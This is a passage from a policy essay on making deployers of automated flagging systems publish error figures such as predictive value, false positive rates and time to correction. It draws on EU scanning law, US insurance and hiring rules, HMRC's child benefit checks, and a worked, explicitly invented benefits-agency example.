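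The missing data affected a decision about the law itself. When the European Commission assessed whether scanning was proportionate, it concluded that the data were insufficient for a definitive answer but that there were "no indications" it was disproportionate. This is weak reassurance, because the reports could hardly have contained such indications. The Commission also says that reviewers "overwhelmingly" confirm flagged material. This is true for Google, which had 28 errors in 3,410 flags over two years, but Yubo's reviewers rejected between one in eight and one in five flagged items. Meta, which accounted for nearly all the flagged items, did not report the results of human review.

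The European Commission had other reasons to favour renewal, including the thousands of children whom police identified in the period. Those identifications are evidence that scanning has benefits, but judging proportionality also requires knowing how many innocent people had their private messages read or their accounts suspended. Even without that number, the new law offers some protection, because companies may not report new images or suspected grooming to the police until a person has confirmed the flag. This makes it important to publish a predictive value both before and after review.

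### American insurers and employers

Since 2026, the US Medicare agency's rule on prior authorization has required insurers to publish the percentages of requests they approved, denied and approved after an appeal in the previous year, along with how long decisions took. The rule covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and plans on the federal insurance marketplace. It does not require insurers to report errors. They can combine the figures for all medical services, excluding drugs, and do not have to say which decisions involved software.

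The denial percentage is only a flag rate, and the appeal percentage comes without the number of appeals, so neither shows how many denials were wrong. Insurers must report the percentage of standard requests "approved after appeal", but the rule doesn't specify the denominator. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests, denies 1,200, and reverses 80 of the 120 denials that patients appeal. It could report 67% (of appeals), 6.7% (of denials) or 0.8% (of requests). KFF's analysis of the first reports treats the figure as a share of appeals, which is the most natural reading of numbers as high as 67%. But an insurer that reported 1% might have rejected almost every appeal or divided by all requests, and a patient choosing a plan could not tell which.

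New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions to have an independent auditor test the tools every year, and to publish a summary of the results. For each group by sex, race and ethnicity, the auditor divides the share of applicants the tool selects by the share selected in the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

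An impact ratio can reveal a disparity that deserves investigation, and auditors can calculate it without deciding who was qualified. Its main limitation is that it therefore doesn't measure how many qualified applicants the tool rejects. Suppose 100 women apply, 50 of them are qualified, and the tool selects 30. The ratio is the same whether all 30 are qualified or none are, but the tool wrongly rejects 20 women in the first case and 50 in the second. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would have an impact ratio close to 1 for every large group and would easily pass the audit.

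Few employers have published even these figures. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers in early 2024 and found audits from only 18. The law applies only if a tool largely replaces an employer's own judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer ignored the law, decided it was exempt or uses no such tool.

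Colorado and California have adopted broader rules, but neither state's rules require deployers to publish error rates. Colorado's 2024 law required deployers of high-risk AI to assess its impact every year and record the metrics they used to evaluate it. Deployers could choose the metrics, and they would have had to give the assessments to the attorney general on request but not to the public. The state postponed the law before it took effect. California's privacy regulations, which apply to automated decisions from January 2027, require businesses to tell people when they use such a system and, with exceptions, to let them opt out and learn how it reached a decision about them. The regulations do not entitle people to know how often the system is wrong.

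## A proposed disclosure standard and the objections to it

Cofone and Strandburg offer the fullest proposal for making deployers publish how often their systems are wrong. They argue that anyone who makes consequential decisions about people acts partly on the public's behalf and may use secrecy to hide careless or self-serving work. Their remedy starts with an "error profile", a system's false positive and false negative rates for the whole population and for important groups. Providers would calculate the profile, and deployers would obtain and publish it, along with how decisions turned out for each group and how well the test data represented the people affected.

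Some error profiles would shift the burden of justification to the deployer. If one kind of error is much more common than the other, or if a disadvantaged group gets worse decisions, the deployer would have to explain why. A good explanation would be enough. Otherwise, the deployer would have to reveal more about the system's design, either to the public or to an auditor, an expert agency or a court. A deployer with no error profile fails the minimum standard, and policymakers might ban the system until the provider supplies one.

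### What an error profile leaves out

A rightful claimant refused is a false positive here, though Cofone and Strandburg call it a false negative. In the benefit-claims example, the agency wrongly flags 1.6% of rightful claimants and misses 20% of wrongful claims. By rate, the system is lopsided in favour of claimants, but by number it is lopsided against them, because it wrongly flags 16,000 people and misses only 1,000 wrongful claims. The article allows a profile to contain either numbers or percentages, and in this example the choice determines what the agency has to justify. In addition, 80% of the flags are wrong, which neither rate shows.

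The article also treats identical error profiles for two groups as good evidence that a system is unbiased. But suppose the system has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 1.6% in both groups. If prevalence is 10% in the first group and 1% in the second, 85% of flags are correct in the first but only 34% in the second. Officials who trust all flags equally will accuse far too many people in the second group.

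Even a careful article can leave out the denominator of an error rate. Cofone and Strandburg write that PredPol, software that predicts crimes, has "99.4% to 99.9% false positives", without saying what the percentage is a share of. It is presumably the share of predictions that were wrong, or one minus the predictive value, because a false positive rate that high would mean PredPol had predicted a crime in almost every case where none occurred.

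Error rates also leave out the burden on people wrongly flagged. The measures the National Audit Office lists from HMRC's child benefit pilot cover suspected fraud, confirmed fraud and losses prevented. None shows how long eligible families went without money, and the auditors have since recommended that HMRC also track claimants' experience.

### Fixing the definitions

The standard proposed here adds predictive value, counts and burden to the error profile. No existing law requires this standard. For every figure, a deployer would have to state the denominator, the reference standard, the period and the version of the system, because a change in any of these can make two figures impossible to compare.

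The child benefit checks are an example. The Detail's *63% of parents wrongly targeted in HMRC child benefit fraud crackdown* compares an error rate of 46% in the pilot with 63% in the first rollout. A Treasury minister replied that the figures were not comparable. He was right, but a fairer comparison looks worse for HMRC. The 46% includes people whom HMRC cleared from employment records without stopping their payments. Of the pilot families whose payments it stopped, 39% were eligible. In the rollout HMRC stopped payments to everyone it investigated, so the comparable figure is 63%.

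The rollout also used a looser reference standard than the pilot, so some families who confirmed their eligibility by telephone might have failed the pilot's test. The figure depends on the date as well. The 63% represented 14,994 families counted as eligible on 30 November 2025, but the number was 14,156 in HMRC's data for April 2026, according to the National Audit Office.

### The completed table

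The benefits agency case is invented. Most of its inputs come from the earlier examples, and † marks those new to this table. The finding is "this claim is wrongful". The figures are for version 3.2 of the system at a single threshold. They cover claims examined in one calendar year, with outcomes followed for three more months. For simplicity, each claimant makes one claim.

| Line | What the deployer counts | Reference standard or source | Result |
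|---|---|---|---|
| People examined | Everyone whose claim the system scored | System logs | 1,000,000 |
| Flags | All outputs against a person, including those staff later withdrew | System logs | 20,000 (2% of people examined) |
| Predictive value | Correct flags / all flags | Blind re-review of 400 random flags | 20% (16–24%) |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags / people who should be cleared | Same re-review | 1.6% (1.5–1.7%) |
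| Sensitivity | Correct flags / all wrongful claims, or "unknown" | Same re-review, plus 8,000 cleared claims† | 79% (roughly 60–90%) |
| Wrongful flags per year | People wrongly flagged, each counted once | Re-review of flags | 16,000 (15,200–16,800) |
| Time to correction | Days from the first effect on a wrongly flagged person until it ends | Case records for the 320 wrong flags in the sample | Median not reached; 288 still uncorrected† |
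| Appeals and reversals | Numbers, and shares of all flags | Appeal records | 2,000 appeals (10%), 1,600 reversals (8%) |
| Severity of upheld findings | The 80 correct flags in the sample, by size of overpayment | Re-review of flags | 48 under £50; 24 from £50 to £1,000; 8 over £1,000 |
| Upheld findings caused by agency error | Share of the same 80 flags | Re-review of flags | 12 of 80 (15%)† |

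The sensitivity figure comes from two random samples of 4,000 cleared claims each. Reviewers found 60 wrongful claims in the sample from the 40,000 with the next-highest scores, which implies about 600 in that group. They found two in the sample from the other 940,000, which implies about 470. The agency therefore missed an estimated 1,070 wrongful claims and caught 4,000 of about 5,070. The range is wide mainly because the second estimate depends on two cases.

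The line on time to correction is the most damaging. The agency could truthfully report that people who won their appeals waited a median of 45 days†, but they are only a tenth of the people it wrongly flagged. If the agency corrects errors only on appeal, about 14,400 people still have a wrong finding against them. There is then no median to report for everyone wrongly flagged, because more than half of the errors have not been corrected. A deployer should therefore start from the wrong flags in its random sample and check how many it had already corrected.

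The agency should publish the same figures for each group, as far as its data allow. Of the 400 audited flags, 100 concerned claimants who need an interpreter†. The agency audited another 300 flags from this group to get a usable estimate.

| | Claimants who need an interpreter† | Other claimants† |
|---|---|---|
| People examined | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Flags | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Flags audited | 400 | 300 |
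| Predictive value | 8% (5–11%) | 24% (19–29%) |
| People wrongly flagged | 4,600 | 11,400 |
| False positive rate | 4.6% | 1.3% |

Rightful claimants who need an interpreter are more than three times as likely to be flagged as other rightful claimants, and flags against their group are less reliable. If sensitivity is similar in both groups, a difference in prevalence can't explain both gaps, because higher prevalence among claimants who need an interpreter could explain only the first and lower prevalence only the second. The presumption that Cofone and Strandburg propose would be useful here because the agency would have to explain the gaps or reveal enough about the system for someone else to find the cause.

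### Would deployers simply catch less?

An agency that has to publish its predictive value can raise the figure by flagging only the most obvious cases. Staff might drop investigations into organised fraud, which is hard to prove, and the public would lose money while the published figure improved. This is a serious objection to any rule that makes predictive value the main metric that agencies must disclose.

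Readers can detect this tactic from the other lines. When the agency in the earlier example raises its threshold, its predictive value rises from 20% to 50%, but its sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%. Even if sensitivity is unknown, readers can see that correct flags fell from 4,000 to 3,000. The agency might reply that fraud has declined, and readers could not disprove this from the other figures. A deployer should therefore not be allowed to report sensitivity as unknown in the year after it raises its threshold.

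The agency could also improve both predictive value and sensitivity by pursuing thousands of trivial breaches, but the severity line would reveal this.

### Cost and unknown truth

The agency cannot reasonably call auditing the 700 flags too expensive. If a full re-review takes half a day, as in the earlier example, the audit would take 350 working days. At £250 a day (also an invented figure), it would cost £87,500, or about 9p for each claim examined.

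Finding missed cases, however, would mean reviewing 8,000 cleared claims, which would take 4,000 working days and cost £1 million, while the system's correct flags uncovered only £2.54 million of overpayments. This cost justifies narrowing the standard. A large deployer should measure sensitivity every three years and after raising its threshold. At other times, it should write "unknown" or give the last result with its date. A smaller deployer could leave sensitivity unknown unless the regulator has reason to think that it is missing serious harm.

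Cofone and Strandburg answer the cost objection by having providers, who already have test data, do the calculation. Providers are the right source for a first estimate, but that estimate cannot replace an audit of the deployer's own cases.

A harder objection is that for some findings nobody knows the truth. Two doctors may disagree about whether a treatment was necessary, and a university may never learn whether a student used AI. Cofone and Strandburg reply that a missing error profile is "itself diagnostic", that group outcomes can be seen without one, and that a duty to publish would make deployers collect better data. The first reply is too harsh on a deployer that has tried to check its decisions and found too little evidence to do so.

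Such a deployer should publish how many flags its reviewers could not settle. Suppose they examine 400 flags and find 200 wrong and 50 right, but cannot decide the other 150. The predictive value is between 12.5% and 50%. If trained reviewers with the full file can't tell whether 150 people broke a rule, the deployer has little basis for punishing those people because of a score.

The geneticists' rule of "no figure, no test" should apply to a deployer that has not tried to check any flags. It may run a pilot, but it should not let flags harm anyone until it has a figure for their predictive value.

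### Who receives which figures

| Audience | What it receives | When |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer, from the provider | Sensitivity and false positive rate by group and threshold, with a description of the test data | Before purchase and with each new version |
| Public | The completed tables, and predictive value for each kind of finding | After a pilot, then every year |
| Regulator | Audit plan and records, threshold, log of changes, sensitivity for each kind of finding | The plan before the audit, the rest with the annual figures |
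| Flagged person | The fact that software flagged her, the data and reasons, how to contest the flag, and how often flags of that kind are right | Before the flag affects her, where possible |

The deployer is responsible for the published figures, but independent reviewers should judge the system's errors, not the staff who run it. The regulator should re-examine some of the cases they review.

Publishing the pilot's results before the full launch lets people object before the system affects them. Landau and colleagues recommend notifying the public before a government decides to automate, because a challenge at that stage can prevent many wrong decisions. They also recommend telling each affected person how the decision was made and what she must present to contest it.

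#### Gaming

Deployers often argue that people will game a system if they know more about it. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), Cofone and Strandburg replied that gaming is possible only in a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure. Their newer article gives the example of a charity that wants employees committed to community service. It could look for applicants who volunteered ten hours a week for five years, or for those who volunteered ten hours once. Few people would fake the five-year commitment, and although anyone can fake the ten-hour one, it was a poor test to begin with.

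The exception is a system that relies on an accurate sign that people can easily change, because its deployer has a good reason to keep the criteria secret. For example, if the police identify gang members by watching a hideout, the gang can move once it finds out.

Cofone and Strandburg slightly overstate their case when they conclude that publishing error rates creates no legitimate concern about gaming. If the benefits agency revealed that it catches 95% of claimants who hide earnings but only 10% of those who use a false identity, fraudsters would know to use a false identity. The public should therefore get one sensitivity figure for the whole system, while the regulator gets a separate one for each kind of fraud. If even the overall figure would encourage fraud, the regulator could let the agency publish a broad range instead.

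Disclosing predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, carries much less risk of helping fraudsters. If 1% of identity flags are correct, a fraudster still doesn't know whether the system catches most false identities or hardly any. The agency can publish the predictive value for each kind of finding, which is also the figure a wrongly flagged claimant most needs.

#### Trade secrets

A provider might object that its customers' error figures reveal valuable information about its product. American law gives some support to the broader argument that disclosure can expose trade secrets. *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI* (Yoo, 2024) cites *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 Supreme Court case, as authority that a government must compensate a company if it discloses trade secrets the company gave it. A rule that forced agencies to publish vendors' code could therefore be expensive.

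The figures in the proposed tables describe what happened to claimants, not how the provider's system works. A competitor who learns that 20% of flags were correct knows that the product could be better, but not how to build a better one. The provider may lose sales because of a bad result, but that is a normal consequence of selling a bad product. The provider can give its model, training data and detailed test results to the regulator in confidence.

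Code would be a poor substitute for the figures. Yoo notes that readers may be unable to tell from it whether a system relies on a stand-in for race or how the system behaves in practice, and he argues for disclosing test results and evaluating systems after release. *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) uses an economic model to argue that regulators do better to audit algorithms than to require every algorithm to be simple enough to be fully transparent, at least when the best algorithm is complex and the company's interests are not too far from the regulator's.

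If a provider's contract forbids customers to publish performance figures, an agency may learn that its system is unreliable and be unable to say so. Public bodies should refuse such terms, and the law should make them unenforceable.

#### Misreading

A predictive value of 20% could produce the headline "Benefit software wrong four times out of five", even though the agency decided 98.3% of claims correctly. Politicians might then scrap a useful system. That would be especially regrettable if each flag led only to a five-minute check of a payslip.

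The agency can reduce this risk by reporting numbers of people and explaining what a flag does to them. It could put this above the table: "We checked 1,000,000 claims and flagged 20,000. About 4,000 of the flagged claims were wrongful and 16,000 were in order. We missed about 1,000 wrongful claims." It should then say whether payments continued while staff reviewed the flagged claims. Some readers will still misunderstand, but a 98% clearance rate misleads them more.

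Telling a flagged person the predictive value may also bias decisions against her. If 95% of flags are right, an official may assume she is guilty and a tribunal may be reluctant to believe her. But the figure describes flags in general, and she may have a payslip that settles her own case. The standard should therefore forbid officials and tribunals to use a high predictive value as evidence against an individual, while allowing them to treat a low one as a reason to check more carefully.

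### When the figures expire

After the pilot, HMRC dropped the upfront employment check from its child benefit checks and also began using travel data from the previous five years instead of the previous 12 months. According to the National Audit Office, the second change was unplanned, and HMRC noticed it only after the rollout had started. The data matching had continued to pick out about the same share of claimants, so nothing looked wrong. HMRC also did not have to tell the board that had approved the rollout about changes to its process.

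Old error figures may therefore no longer apply even if the flag rate is stable. Suppose that after an update, the benefits agency's model still flags 20,000 people, but 8,000 of them were not flagged before. If 3,000 of the 12,000 remaining flags are correct and only 400 of the new ones are, predictive value falls from 20% to 17% while the clearance rate stays at 98%.

The agency can detect this by running the old and new versions on the same past claims before it switches. If the new version replaces more than 5% of the flags, the agency should audit a fresh sample within three months. The 5% threshold is a reasonable starting point, though no study supports that exact number. The agency should compare each new version with the last one it audited. Otherwise, 20 updates that each replaced 4% of the flags at random could leave fewer than half of the original flags in place and never trigger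 an audit.

Deployers should have to disclose new figures after some changes even if the model stays the same. These include a new threshold, a new data source, a different group of people to examine, the removal of a human check, and a harsher consequence for those flagged. Landau and colleagues similarly recommend retesting after any non-trivial modification. An annual audit would catch errors that arise from changes in the world, even without a change to the system. Yoo gives the example of Zillow, whose house-buying algorithm lost billions after the pandemic altered the property market.

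HMRC has moved the child benefit checks from their cautious restart to a "controlled business-as-usual process", according to Marks. During the restart, a separate team reviewed the handling of every case. If HMRC has since reduced those reviews or brought in less experienced staff, it would have to publish new figures under this rule rather than rely on the restart results.

#### Choosing a convenient model

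A subtler objection is that a deployer can meet every published metric and still manipulate individual decisions, because many models can be equally accurate overall yet disagree about particular people. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models on each of four standard datasets. They then looked for people whose decision they could reverse by switching from the model an honest analyst would have chosen to one whose error score was at most 1% worse.

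| Dataset | Reversible with one metric | Reversible with several metrics |
|---|---|---|
| German loan applicants | 48.5% | 35.0% |
| COMPAS defendants | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| Home-equity credit applicants | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Income, from US census data | 4.6% | 3.4% |

The additional metrics included a check on how evenly the model treated different groups. Requiring them made manipulation harder but did not prevent it. These percentages include everyone for whom at least one suitable model existed, and each person might need a different one, so a deployer could not reverse a third of its decisions at once.

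Chou and colleagues also showed that someone who edits a flexible model's parameters directly can reverse almost any single decision without changing the others in the data. An auditor who can only submit cases and read the answers would not detect the edit. The annual tables would not reveal it either, because one altered decision in a million makes no visible difference to them.

This matters most when someone contests a decision. The agency could retrain its system until it found a version that reproduced the original flag, then tell the tribunal that its latest model had confirmed the result. Chou and colleagues recommend keeping dated versions, so that a tribunal can assess a decision using the model that produced it. The regulator should hold a copy of each version, or at least a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change.

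They also recommend pre-registration, in which analysts commit to a plan before they start. None of the 54 laws, guidance documents and standards they reviewed requires it. They doubt that it suits models that companies update constantly, but it suits an annual audit well. Before the agency draws its 400 flags, it should file the definition of a wrong flag, the sampling method and the rule for settling disagreements, so that it cannot try several definitions and publish the most flattering one.

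### What small deployers may leave out

A school that flags 12 essays a year would have margins of error too wide to be useful, and a breakdown by group might identify a student. A deployer with fewer than 100 flags a year could leave out predictive value, the false positive rate, sensitivity, severity and group figures. It would still publish how many people it examined and flagged, how many flags it found to be wrong or could not settle, how many people appealed, and how long corrections took. The cut-off is a judgement, but it should depend on the number of flags rather than the size of the deployer, because a company with five employees can screen a million people.

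Pooling cases across schools would supply the missing figures. If 50 schools each sent the regulator the outcomes of 12 flags from the same product, the regulator would have 600 cases. If 150 of those flags were right, the predictive value would be 25%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. The regulator should do the pooling, because the provider has an interest in the result. Schools differ, so the pooled figure would be only a rough guide for any one of them, but it would be a better guide than the provider's own test.

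Small deployers should not be exempt from checking individual flags. A wrong accusation does as much harm to a student at a small school as at a large one, and a school with 12 flags has time to examine them all before it acts.

### Legal exposure and weak compliance

Lawyers might advise a deployer not to look for its errors. Once the benefits agency publishes that about 14,400 people still have wrong findings against them, those people have evidence they could use to sue. A large gap in error rates between groups could also support a discrimination claim. An agency that never audits its flags has no such evidence to hand over. A disclosure duty could therefore lead deployers to define "wrong" as narrowly as possible, or to claim that their software does not make decisions.

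New York City's hiring law shows how easily deployers can avoid disclosure. *Null Compliance* (2024) found audits from only 18 of 391 employers and the required notice to applicants from just 13. The state comptroller concluded in December 2025 that the city's enforcement was "ineffective" and that its compliance reviews were inaccurate, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

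A disclosure law should make it clear why an organisation has disclosed nothing. Every organisation in a covered field, such as benefits or health insurance, should declare each year whether it uses software to flag people. The regulator should decide who is exempt and inspect some of the organisations that say they use no such software.

Secrecy has legal risks of its own. A Dutch court struck down SyRI, a government system that combined personal data from different sources to detect welfare fraud, because it violated the right to privacy and several data-protection principles. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the most important failing was that the government had not been transparent enough about how it used the data. The article cautions that the judgment has little bearing on fraud detection in general and that a court might approve a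 similar system with greater transparency. Publishing error figures would not have been enough to save SyRI, but the lack of transparency contributed to the ruling against it.

Legal exposure still justifies one concession. The regulator should not fine a deployer for errors its audit finds if the deployer follows its filed audit plan, publishes the result and corrects the errors within a fixed period, such as 90 days. To avoid a fine, the benefits agency would have to correct the findings for the 288 people in its sample and also re-review or withdraw the remaining findings, because it would know that thousands of them were wrong. The people it had wrongly flagged could still sue for their losses.
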